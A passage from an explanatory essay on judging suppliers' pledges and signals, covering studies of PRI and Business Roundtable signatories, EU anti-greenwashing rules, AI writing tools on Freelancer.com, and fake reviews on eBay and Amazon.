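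Everything then depends on identity, the trainee's question in the London bank. An agent can change its name far more easily than a person can change their face. An operator that is a registered company with premises and a licence is harder to replace, so penalties need to reach the operator. Forfeitable deposits also make exaggeration expensive, even for an agent that does not expect to keep its name.

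The taxi trade has had to deal with false drivers as well as false passengers. A thief who steals a New York yellow cab cannot use it for long, because other drivers can look out for its medallion number and passengers can compare his face with the driver's photograph. In Derry, where more than two thirds of the 1,500 taxis were illegal, a trade association proposed a common logo containing one number for the firm and another for the driver. An AI agent's identifier would also need to identify both the firm and the agent, because with only the agent's number, a firm could discard a dishonest agent and start again with a clean record.

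## Company pledges and green claims

Company pledges are the closest human counterpart to an AI supplier's statement of values. They concern conduct towards workers, communities and nature rather than skill, and investors and customers use them to decide whom to deal with. A large company cannot easily change its name, so researchers can compare its promises with its later conduct.

### Investors who signed the Principles for Responsible Investment

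The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) are six commitments that a group of large investors launched in 2006 with support from the United Nations. The first is to take environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues into account in investment decisions. Signatories pay a small annual fee and publish a yearly report on what they have done. By the end of 2020 they together managed more than $100 trillion.

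Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, followed 448 actively managed US funds whose parent firms had signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. In the six quarters after signing, the funds' quarterly net inflows were higher than before by 4.9% of assets. Their portfolios did not become more responsible by any of the three sets of ESG ratings the study used. The funds did not buy more of the highly rated companies or sell more of the poorly rated ones, and the companies they held became involved in slightly more controversies. The funds had not been ahead of others on ESG before signing, either. Only funds that picked shares by quantitative methods improved, and only a little.

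Kim and Yoon could not observe private conversations between funds and companies, so they may have missed some efforts. The ratings are also crude. Fund scores based on two of the three sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.07, which suggests that the raters measure quite different things. Still, a serious change of policy would probably have shown up in at least one set.

For a mimic, signing brought a large gain and required almost no sacrifice, and the expected penalty was close to zero. The PRI organisation had no minimum requirements until 2018 and expelled no one during the period that Kim and Yoon studied. It announced its first expulsions in September 2020.

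*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared 684 signatories of the pledge around the world with other institutional investors between 2003 and 2017. Outside the United States, signatories held shares with better ESG ratings than non-signatories did, and their ratings improved after they signed, relative to similar investors that had not. US signatories' holdings were rated no better than those of other US investors, and their ratings did not improve after they signed. Worldwide, signatories scored only about 0.06 higher, on a scale where one unit is roughly the standard deviation of individual companies' ratings.

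Gibson Brandon and colleagues used the yearly reports to sort signatories by what they said they were doing. Those that claimed to apply ESG methods to all their shares filed 57% of the US reports and 74% of the others. In the United States, this group held fewer shares in tobacco, alcohol, gambling and fossil fuels, but its overall ratings were no better than those of investors that had never signed. US signatories that reported no ESG methods at all had worse ratings than non-signatories. The poor ratings were concentrated among those that had recently earned low returns, served the general public rather than professional clients, had joined late or had a record of misconduct in their own operations.

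US signatories, even those that reported doing nothing, nevertheless attracted more money than non-signatories. Outside the United States, signing brought no extra money, and signatories that applied ESG methods fully attracted less than non-signatories. The pledge therefore predicted conduct only where signing did not bring in more money. This is what we would expect if mimics sign when it is profitable, but the comparison is not a clean test, because regulation and investors' motives also differ between the United States and other countries.

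### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large US companies. It committed them to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, checked 141 of the companies against records of penalties for breaking federal law. Since signatories are unusually large, they weighted 3,961 other companies so that the two groups matched in size, profitability, growth and other financial characteristics. The table shows how common violations were in 2018 and 2020, before and after the statement:

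| Type of violation | Share of all companies with at least one in a year | How much likelier among signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 54.3% | 21.2 percentage points |
| Labour | 37.8% | 14.3 percentage points |
| Environmental | 19.7% | 10.8 percentage points |

The gap did not narrow after the companies signed. Signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue than other companies, counting emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought, and spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying. The two groups did not differ on some serious matters, such as large settlements over pay and discrimination.

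A company with more factories or more frequent inspections will receive more penalties even if it behaves no worse, and weighting by financial characteristics may not remove this effect. The signatories' higher level of violations is therefore weaker evidence against them than their lack of improvement. However, the later data cover only 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted business and the pledge was still new.

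Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same statement. They regard signing as a costly signal because an executive who doesn't share the stated values is more likely to act against them later, and so faces a greater risk of public shaming. In their data, the ratings firm Refinitiv scored signatories higher than other companies in 2019 and 2021 on workers, communities, human rights and the environment. Signatories' scores also improved more on communities and, less certainly, on workers, but not on the environment. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely than other companies to leave Russia.

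The two studies disagree mainly about which facts matter. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also find that Refinitiv rates the signatories more highly, but they cite evidence that such ratings reflect how much a company discloses, not how well it obeys the law or how much carbon it emits. Penalties are a better test of a pledge because a company can't improve its penalty record by publishing more, but they are little help in judging companies that do more than the law requires. The withdrawals from Russia are real conduct, but the effect is small and comes from a decision made under intense international scrutiny. If ratings mainly reward disclosure, the good results for PRI signatories outside the United States may also be partly due to their buying shares in companies that publish a lot.

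It is unclear what the companies gained by signing. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no share-price reaction in the first days. Dammann and Lawrence found a positive one but warn that it may be a statistical artefact. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that signatories wanted to draw attention to their good ratings or to distract regulators from their records, but could not test either explanation.

Some corporate talk does predict conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a study by Chava, Du and Malakar in which companies that discussed environmental topics on calls with financial analysts later released fewer toxic substances, and those that discussed social topics later received better employee reviews. One explanation they offer is that executives on these calls are often answering questions, which leaves less room for self-promotion than volunteering a statement does.

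A company can give stronger evidence of its commitment by binding itself legally. In many US states, it can become a benefit corporation, whose board must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Dammann and Lawrence note that few listed companies have done so. They see the Roundtable statement's low cost and flexibility as advantages, but these also make it easier for a mimic to sign.

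### What silence reveals when claims can be proved

A buyer cannot check a general pledge when a company makes it. But if a company can prove a claim, buyers can also learn from its silence. Suppose that suppliers' safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and that buyers pay 1 for each point they expect. A supplier can publish its audited score or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false score.

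If no supplier publishes its score, buyers assume the average of 50, so every supplier above 50 gains by publishing. The rest then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst suppliers are silent. Honest suppliers disclose even though no law requires it, and buyers learn almost every score.

If the audit costs something, fewer suppliers disclose their scores. Suppose it costs *k* and suppliers below some score *t* stay silent. Buyers assume that a silent supplier is worth *t*/2, so a supplier at *t* breaks even by publishing when *t* − *k* = *t*/2, or *t* = 2*k*. The bottom fifth of suppliers stay silent if the audit costs 10, and all suppliers stay silent if it costs 50.

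Disclosure also depends on how many buyers read the scores. If only a share *r* do and the rest pay every supplier 50, the threshold for publishing rises to 2*k*/*r*. With an audit cost *k* of 10, four fifths of suppliers publish when every buyer reads the scores, half when 40% of buyers do, and none when only 20% do.

Some suppliers may be silent because they have nothing to publish. Suppose audits are free and every buyer reads the scores, but 30% of suppliers, good and bad alike, have never been audited and cannot get an audit in time. Audited suppliers with poor scores can now hide among them. Those scoring below about 35 stay silent, and buyers assume about that score for any silent supplier, even though the unaudited suppliers average 50.

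The argument fails completely for claims that nobody can check, because every supplier will write "100" and buyers will go back to paying 50. Buyers may still hold silence against a supplier, but then every supplier will simply have to make the claim, like the education requirement that everybody meets in Spence's model. A buyer can therefore reasonably hold a missing accident rate against a supplier, but it can learn very little from a missing statement of concern for workers.

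### Shopping agents that reward transparency

Rajgopal argues in a Columbia Business School article that customer pressure is the best remaining check on company pledges until someone can enforce them. He cites the boycotts of Nike over child labour as an example, but what customers can find out limits this pressure.

*Agentic Shopping Makes Conscious Consumerism Actually Work*, a 2026 essay, proposes that AI agents could remove this limit. Shoppers have too little time to study how companies make things, so companies have little reason to tell them, and a company that says nothing looks normal. Agents could read everything, so companies with good practices would start to publish more, agents would reward them, and silence would become a bad sign. An agent buying a chicken breast might consult records of that bird's life, backed by auditable video.

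In the essay's numerical example, when the share of buyers who read the scores rises from 20% to 100%, the share of suppliers that disclose rises from zero to four fifths. The PRI reports suggest that closer reading could also matter for clients choosing investment firms. Some US signatories reported applying no ESG methods, and clients still gave them more money than non-signatories received. An agent that read the reports could have avoided those firms. But it would have gained less from the reports of US firms that claimed to apply ESG methods fully, because their portfolios were mostly no better rated than anyone else's.

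The proposal is weaker where it would let companies choose what to report and in what form. A company that measures ten things can publish the three that look best, and a buyer who doesn't know what was measured cannot tell whether a missing figure is bad or was never collected. An agent that favoured companies just for disclosing more would repeat the mistake that Raghunandan and Rajgopal attribute to ESG ratings. A fixed list of questions would make omissions more informative. So would records written by someone other than the company, such as the federal penalties in Raghunandan and Rajgopal's study, which an agent could look up for every supplier it considers.

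Most of the essay's examples are facts about production, which it is at least possible to prove. Camera footage that the seller cannot choose or edit can show how much space a chicken had, but not whether the farm would keep giving its chickens that space if feed became more expensive. A reader commented beneath the essay that many shoppers care only about price and taste, and that agents would remove them even further from the supply chain. Agents that shop for such people would not increase the share of buyers who reward disclosure.

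Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, has a similar aim, which it calls "conscious commerce". In its *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Ginny Fahs, its director of product research and development, says that agents' choices should reflect what buyers care about, such as ethical labour, sustainability and affordability. She wants these values "encoded in the market itself". The technical standards that the payment companies Stripe and Visa described at the webinar establish whom an agent is acting for and what its owner has approved, but not whether a seller treats its workers well. Fahs also warned that sellers can sway agents with claims written to appeal to language models.

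### Which green claims EU law requires companies to prove

A law can help buyers by banning claims that a company cannot prove. The European Union's Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, began to apply on 27 September 2026. Segal (2026), in *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force*, reports that when the European Commission proposed the rules, it cited studies in which more than half of companies' green claims were vague or misleading and 40% had no support at all. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures are not mimicry rates, but they show how little a buyer could learn from such claims. The main rules are as follows:

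| Claim | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| A general environmental claim, such as "eco-friendly" | Proof, without which the claim is illegal |
| "Climate neutral" or a similar claim about a product, based on paying for emission cuts elsewhere | Nothing can justify it; the claim is illegal |
| A sustainability label | An official certification scheme or a public authority behind the label |
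| A future environmental target | A detailed, realistic public plan with deadlines and resources, which an independent expert has verified |
| A claim that a product is durable or repairable | A factual basis |

According to the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* (2026), a company may make a general claim such as "green" only if the whole product is better for the environment than conventional ones and a trustworthy scheme, such as the official EU Ecolabel, has certified it. The Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, adds that almost half of the 230 ecolabels available in the EU had weak verification or none. Buyers had little more reason to trust those labels than the company's own word. The EU directive now requires independent verification.

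A second proposed law, the Green Claims Directive, was meant to complete the system but has not been passed. The Commission's 2023 proposal would have required companies to support specific environmental claims with scientific evidence and have an independent body check them before publication. Segal writes that work on it effectively stopped in 2025 over concerns about the burden on small businesses, and that lawmakers had not returned to it by late September 2026.

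As a result, Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, European companies are no longer allowed to make unfounded environmental claims but have no clear way to prove true ones. An airline cannot advertise a carbon-neutral flight, and a cosmetics company needs evidence before it says that its sunscreen does not harm coral reefs, but neither has a standard procedure to follow. Some honest companies may prefer to say nothing. They would resemble the suppliers without an audit in the numerical example, and a shopping agent that treated their silence as evidence against them would misjudge them.

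The directive comes closest to regulating declared values in its rule on future targets. Under that rule, a company can promise to meet an environmental target only if it has a plan that an outsider has examined. The Business Roundtable's statement included no such plan. The rule covers only environmental targets, so a company can still promise to treat its workers fairly without publishing a plan. Enforcement may also be uneven at first, since many member states are late in writing the directive into national law, according to the Bureau.

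The directive also amends consumer law, so it protects consumers but not firms that buy from other firms. The furniture maker would have to set similar terms itself. Its agent could ignore any promise about working conditions unless it came with dates, a budget and the name of an outside expert who had checked the plan. The agent could then contact that expert directly.

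## Job applications after AI writing tools

AI writing tools have done little to make company pledges harder to believe, because pledges never took much effort to write. Letters written for a particular job, however, used to take workers time, and employers used them to choose between strangers. The letters mainly signalled ability, but they also suggested that the worker had paid attention to the employer's needs, which is closer to a value such as diligence. Language models removed most of the effort of writing them within months, and records from one online labour market show the effects.

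### What a tailored proposal was worth

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, about halfway through that period.

Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model score each proposal on nine questions. Five asked whether the worker had engaged with this job, for example by showing that they understood its complexity. The other four covered qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. Questions about the particular job counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The total ran from 0 to 18. Galdin and Silbert measured effort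 as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

In that period, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids averaged about $149. Proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, even when Galdin and Silbert compared only applications by the same person. Among workers who got the job, those whose proposals scored three points higher on tailoring were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Much of this link reflected effort, which employers could not observe directly.

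In applications from late March 2024 onwards, one standard deviation more tailoring was worth only $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a job would end with a five-star rating. Effort still predicted this almost as strongly as before, but the text of a proposal was no longer a reliable sign of effort. In April 2023 the platform had introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals from this tool scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took workers longer scored lower. Among proposals written without the tool, those that took longer were still more tailored, although Galdin and Silbert could not tell which of these workers had used ChatGPT outside the platform.

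The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, probably because some workers used AI and others did not. Employers could still see which proposals fitted the job best, but fit was a poor guide to who would do it well. An AI agent that compares suppliers' statements of values could have the same problem if the best-fitting statements come from the suppliers with the best writing tools.

### A simulated market without the signal

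Galdin and Silbert estimated how much the loss of the signal changed who got hired by modeling the market before ChatGPT and simulating what would happen if proposals carried no information. Comparing the two periods cannot isolate this effect, because language models also affected how people write code and which tasks employers outsource.

In the model, each worker chooses a price and an amount of effort *e*, which costs the worker *e*²/(2*A*), where *A* is larger for more able workers. More effort produces a more tailored proposal on average, and employers weigh the ability they expect against the price. A worker keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to expected earnings. Extra effort costs *e*/*A* per unit, so a worker who puts in twice as much effort as another for the same extra earnings per unit must have twice the *A*. Galdin and Silbert used this reasoning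 to infer each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the bids and efforts in their data.

They then simulated a market in which writing proposals took no effort. Everyone could send an equally good proposal, so employers ignored proposals and judged workers by price, country, platform reputation and how soon they had applied. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed such a shift in actual hiring, and in the real market tailoring kept some of its value.

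Able workers cannot easily make up for the loss by bidding low, because they tend to have slightly higher costs. Able workers with the highest costs get 24% fewer jobs. The least able workers with the highest costs get 39% more, though from a low base, because employers can no longer tell that they are weak. Employers lose almost nothing, because the average winning bid falls by 5%, roughly offsetting the loss from hiring weaker workers. A buyer that screens for honesty might lose more, because a slightly lower price will not cover the cost of a concealed defect.

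Employers had little else by which to judge workers' ability, since observable characteristics, including reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of its variation. Employers did value workers in the highest reputation group about $87 more than newcomers, other things being equal. But the model defines "ability" as whatever makes effort on a proposal easier, and reputation was almost no guide to that. The simulated hiring figures depend on the same definition.

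### What employers used instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers reacted during the first five months of the platform's writing tool. They used 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, including some from the months before the launch. Only workers on certain membership plans received the tool, so the others could be used as a comparison group. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how much a proposal's important words overlapped with those in the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers who had previously written generic proposals.

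After the AI writing tool launched, the link between tailoring and a worker's chance of being contacted by an employer fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with employer contact fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so workers who still wrote their own proposals got less credit for tailoring them. Only about 17% of proposals after the launch came from the tool. Even allowing for some workers who used ChatGPT instead, this suggests that a signal can lose much of its value well before every candidate copies it. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch discounted tailoring by about half, and others by just over a quarter.

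Employers turned to workers' reputations instead. The link between reputation and being contacted became 22% stronger, which favours established workers over newcomers. If Galdin and Silbert's 3% figure is right, reputation replaced little of what employers used to learn from proposals. Yet Cui and colleagues found no clear change in the share of jobs filled, the share completed, or wages.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Even in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs filled falls by only 1.5%, so the total could stay stable while the people getting the work change. However, the simulated fall in wages did not appear. The stable completion rate is also some reassurance, though it is a crude measure of quality. Five months may be too short to show the full effect.

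Workers sent more than three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute of clicking the button, but those who spent longer editing were more successful. About three more minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of winning the job, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. The extra effort may have helped, but workers may also edit more carefully when a job suits them.

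### When AI help leaves a signal intact

AI help can even make a signal more informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, AI help, and chance. The employer knows that AI is available but sees only the total. Everyone chooses the same effort in equilibrium, so the employer can account for it. The average squared error in the employer's estimate of expertise is then (1 − *ρ*²)*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of expertise and *ρ* is its correlation with the quality of the pitch.

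The table applies this formula to invented numbers. Expertise and chance each have a variance of 1, and so does AI help where it differs between writers. In the last two rows, the covariance between expertise and AI help is −0.5 and 0.5.

| AI help | Employer's average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The same for everyone | 0.50 |
| Varies, but not with expertise | 0.67 |
| Greater for non-experts | 0.88 |
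| Greater for experts | 0.44 |

AI writing tools make pitches less informative when they help some applicants more than others. If they improved every pitch equally, employers could subtract the improvement and lose nothing. *Muddled Information*, a 2019 paper by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik that Cui and colleagues cite, analyses this problem for gaming in general. People differ both in the property that matters and in how well they can game the signal, so a strong signal may reflect either. When more depends on the signal, people game it harder, and it reveals less about the property.

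Which model fits depends on whether the property being judged affects the quality of the text. In Galdin and Silbert's model, ability only makes writing easier, so readers can't infer ability from the text when writing takes no effort. In Cowgill and colleagues' model, experts write better pitches at any level of effort. A general statement of values is closer to Galdin and Silbert's model, because anyone can write one. A detailed account of how a workshop stores its solvents might still favour a supplier that actually stores them that way, at least until language models can invent the details equally well.

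Cowgill and colleagues tested their theory in 2023. They asked 343 people to write pitches, either for jobs in data science and management consulting or for start-ups in retail and education. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they had not, first alone and then with ChatGPT. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches had AI help, estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

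ChatGPT made the pitches slightly better and much more alike. Half the writers were experts, and evaluators put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT. But they had more trouble telling experts from non-experts when the writers used ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that accuracy fell by 4% to 9%, and evaluators said they would pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research.

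This is modest evidence of harm. The plain average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. The pitches were also a poor guide even without ChatGPT, so there was little information to lose. An evaluator who answered "50%" every time would have had an error of 0.25.

Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, by contrast, experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, and evaluators' errors fell on one measure but did not clearly change on another. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew the English terms of their field and so could direct the tool better. AI suppliers that all use similar language models would probably differ less in writing skill than these people did. That would make their statements easier to compare, but it would not help a buyer if sincere and insincere suppliers said the same things.

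### When cheaper writing makes everyone write more

Tools that make writing easier may leave able workers worse off if those workers can still outdo their imitators. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models workers who buy AI help to impress an employer who cannot see how they produced their applications. AI saves less able workers more effort, so it narrows the difference in effort that makes an application a credible signal of ability.

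Suppose that being recognised as able is worth 10 units of effort to a worker. Without AI, each point of quality in an application takes a less able worker 2 units and an able worker 1. An able worker must reach 5 points, which takes 5 units, because matching that would take a less able worker all 10. If AI reduces the effort per point to 0.8 and 0.5 units, the able worker must reach 12.5 points, which takes 6.25 units. Proving ability then takes more effort, even though each point takes everyone less and the employer learns exactly as much as before. If AI made the effort per point equal for both, able workers would have to spend everything they stood to gain.

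Vaccari notes that a related 2026 paper by Cetemen and Ozdenoren also finds that cheaper AI can raise the performance people need to stand out. On Freelancer.com, however, employers became less willing to reward tailored proposals, rather than demanding more tailoring. This may be because there is a limit to how tailored a short proposal can be, so an able worker cannot outdo an imitator who has reached it.

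In Vaccari's model, workers can also offer evidence that is harder for AI to replace, such as a supervised work trial. If employers can give long enough trials, the trials alone can separate able workers from the rest. But allowing modestly longer trials can backfire when one company sells the AI help. The company may stop serving able workers, who used its tool to stand out, and redesign or reprice the tool for less able workers who want to pass as able. This depends on the company having the power to set its own terms. Vaccari finds that when companies with the same existing technology compete, employers can identify able workers. Buyers of AI services therefore have a reason to ask who supplies the candidates' writing tools and what those suppliers gain from better imitation.

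### Free statements that help both sides

Language models weaken a signal less if it never depended on effort. For example, employers in Horton and colleagues' field experiment stated whether they wanted experts or beginners, which took no effort, and they apparently answered truthfully. Some employers answered without knowing whether job-seekers would see their reply, which the platform then decided at random. The researchers could therefore compare employers who had given the same answer and differed only in whether job-seekers saw it.

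Showing the answers led to better matches, though not more of them. Employers bought more hours of work, even when they had asked for experts and were paying higher wages. Workers also sent somewhat fewer applications in total, so the same number of matches took less searching.

The statements worked because both sides wanted a good match. In an invented example, beginners charge 25 and experts charge 60. An employer with a simple task gains 60 from a beginner's work and 70 from an expert's, so it keeps 35 by hiring a beginner but only 10 by hiring an expert, and has no reason to ask for experts. An employer with a complex task gains 40 from a beginner's work and 120 from an expert's, so it keeps 15 with a beginner and 60 with an expert, and has no reason to ask for beginners. Workers also benefit because they avoid wasting applications on employers who do not want them.

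If an expert were worth 110 on the simple task, both employers would ask for experts, and workers would learn nothing from the statement. Horton and colleagues' model likewise requires employers' preferences to differ enough that honesty is in their interest.

Galdin and Silbert draw a similar distinction between writing to persuade and writing to inform. They suggest that in a less crowded market, workers could use language models to explain which kinds of job they want. In their data from Freelancer.com, the average coding job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. Most applicants therefore probably cared more about getting a job than about which one they got. Cowgill and colleagues also think AI could help people communicate such preferences, but warn that people may sometimes still have a reason to fake them.

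The furniture maker could therefore describe its needs truthfully, since a false description would attract unsuitable suppliers. But nobody can see how candid a supplier is, whereas in Horton and colleagues' model everyone can see how able a worker is, so a beginner cannot pass as an expert after reading that an employer wants one.

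## Fake reviews and bought reputations

A buyer can't tell from a supplier's own statements how candid it is, but earlier customers may have found out. A reputation system is a public record of past dealings, usually ratings by earlier partners. It lets the buyer use what those partners learned, and it gives a supplier that cares only about money a reason to behave well. Both benefits depend on genuine ratings, and some sellers buy fake ones.

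### When future sales outweigh cheating today

Suppose an honest supplier earns 2 a month. By hiding a defect it could earn an extra 8 once, but nobody would buy from it afterwards. To compare the two, economists use a discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of 1 that will arrive next month. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the supplier may go out of business in the meantime. The profits that the supplier would lose by cheating are worth

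2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ + … = 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

They are worth 18 if *δ* is 0.9, so the supplier stays honest, but only 4.7 if *δ* is 0.7, so it cheats. The supplier switches from honesty to cheating when *δ* falls below 0.8.

The calculation assumes that every cheated buyer reports it. If only half do, the expected loss at 0.9 falls from 18 to 9, barely enough to deter cheating. It also assumes that a cheat cannot come back. If it can return under a new name and, as a newcomer, earns 1 a month less for five months, it loses only about 3.7 and cheating is profitable.

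Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) reason in *The value of reputation on eBay* that a good reputation must earn a seller enough extra to cover the cost of building it. They also reason that buyers must put all sellers with no record, including honest ones, at some disadvantage, because anyone with a bad record can start again as a newcomer.

### What an established name earned on eBay

Resnick and colleagues measured the extra earnings with help from their co-author John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer. On eBay at the time, buyers and sellers could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after an auction, and each listing showed the seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones. Swanson had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other from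 a new account. He described, packed and shipped all the lots with the same care.

Across 198 pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those under the new names. Allowing for the unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name. Most earlier studies compared different sellers, whose higher prices might have come from better goods or better listings. The experiment rules out those explanations, but its estimate is imprecise, and the true premium could plausibly lie between about zero and almost 20%.

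An 8% premium on a $15 lot is $1.20. If Swanson had kept a buyer's $15, sent nothing and lost his premium, he would have been worse off after 13 more sales. If his reputation had won him a single $10,000 order and he had kept that money instead, he would have had to sell more than 8,000 $15 lots without the premium to lose as much. A buyer with a large order should therefore check whether a supplier's record comes from deals of similar size.

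In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative comments on each, saying the goods did not match the description. Over the next 35 pairs of lots, these accounts did no worse than new accounts without complaints. Yet a complaint on a short record is a useful warning. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier complaint. The difference is statistically significant, although the second figure is based on only seven such ratings in 280 sales.

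A first complaint can also start a seller's decline. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, by Cabral and Hortacsu, tests a model of this decline on eBay sellers' histories. In the model, a seller with a damaged reputation has less to protect and makes less effort. Its sales and prices fall, and further complaints arrive faster. Sellers with worse records are also more likely to leave, and some may return under another name. The eBay data broadly fit these predictions. A screener should therefore give recent ratings more weight than a lifetime average, since a supplier about to leave has almost no future sales to lose.

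Cabral and Hortacsu also describe sellers who built a record by buying things. eBay combined the ratings a person earned as a buyer with those earned as a seller, so a newcomer could earn good ratings for paying promptly before selling anything. In their model, good sellers gain more from doing this than bad sellers do, so a bought reputation need not mislead anyone.

### How sellers bought five-star reviews on Amazon

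Fake reviews are meant to look real, so it is hard to study whether good or bad sellers buy them. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio avoided this problem by watching sellers recruit reviewers. The sellers used private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews, although some people and requests appeared in several groups.

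A reviewer bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and then received a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra, an average of $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States with a history of reviews, asked them to wait ten days before posting and encouraged them to write at length and add photographs. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "verified purchase".

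From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked requests for fake reviews more or less at random, found the products on Amazon and noted when each seller's requests began and ended. The sample came to about 1,500 products, most of them neither new nor unpopular. Only 17 sought fake reviews in their first week on sale, and only about 8% had no reviews when the assistants first saw a request. Their average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier campaigns may have raised it. The products ranged from humidifiers to phone batteries, and almost none came from a well-known brand.

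He and colleagues also worked out how many extra sales a seller needs to cover the cost of one fake review. The seller gives away a product and loses the sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. The table applies their formula to a $25 product with an 8% commission. The first two rows are their example, and the other two extend it.

| Cost of making the product | Cost of one fake review | Profit on a real sale | Real sales needed to pay for it |
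|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $24.40 | $3 | 8.1 |
| $15 | $19.40 | $8 | 2.4 |
| $5 | $9.40 | $18 | 0.5 |
| Almost nothing | $4.40 | $23 | 0.2 |

In Spence's model, education identifies productive workers because they can get it more easily. With fake reviews, the seller of the shoddier product has the advantage, because a product that is cheaper to make is cheaper to give away and earns more on each real sale. The formula leaves out the risk of punishment and the possibility that a better product wins more sales from each review. The last row applies to software. If an AI supplier can serve one more customer at almost no cost, one real sale pays for about five fake reviews.

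### What happened when the buying stopped

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 and fell back within two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for weeks. But many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, which could also explain the extra sales.

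To separate these causes, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio used Amazon's sudden purge of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge benefited little from the fake reviews, but were otherwise similar to sellers who recruited at other times. By comparing the two groups, the researchers found that fake reviews improved products' sales rank by about 16%, as they summarise in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*.

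After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the average rating of new reviews fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks. Sales dropped, and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for young products. Some economists had argued that fake reviews might do little harm, because a good new product needs a few reviews to get started and its maker gains the most from them when satisfied customers come back. If that were the usual case, ratings should have stayed high. Some of the fall reflects the end of the fake five-star reviews, but ratings ended up lower than before the campaigns, and the new one-star reviews complained more about quality. Inflated ratings may also have led buyers to expect too much and so to judge the products more harshly.

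Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, long after the extra sales. The deleted reviews were longer than the rest and had more photographs, and 98% came from verified purchases. These features, which reviewers had added to look genuine, evidently did not prevent deletion.

### Who fakes, and what a purchase requirement changes

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post one at the time, with those on Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A faker on Expedia had to pay for a room with a card, which also told the site who they were. Mayzlin and colleagues looked for kinds of hotel whose reviews differed between the two sites in the way that faking would predict,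 and did not try to identify individual fakes.

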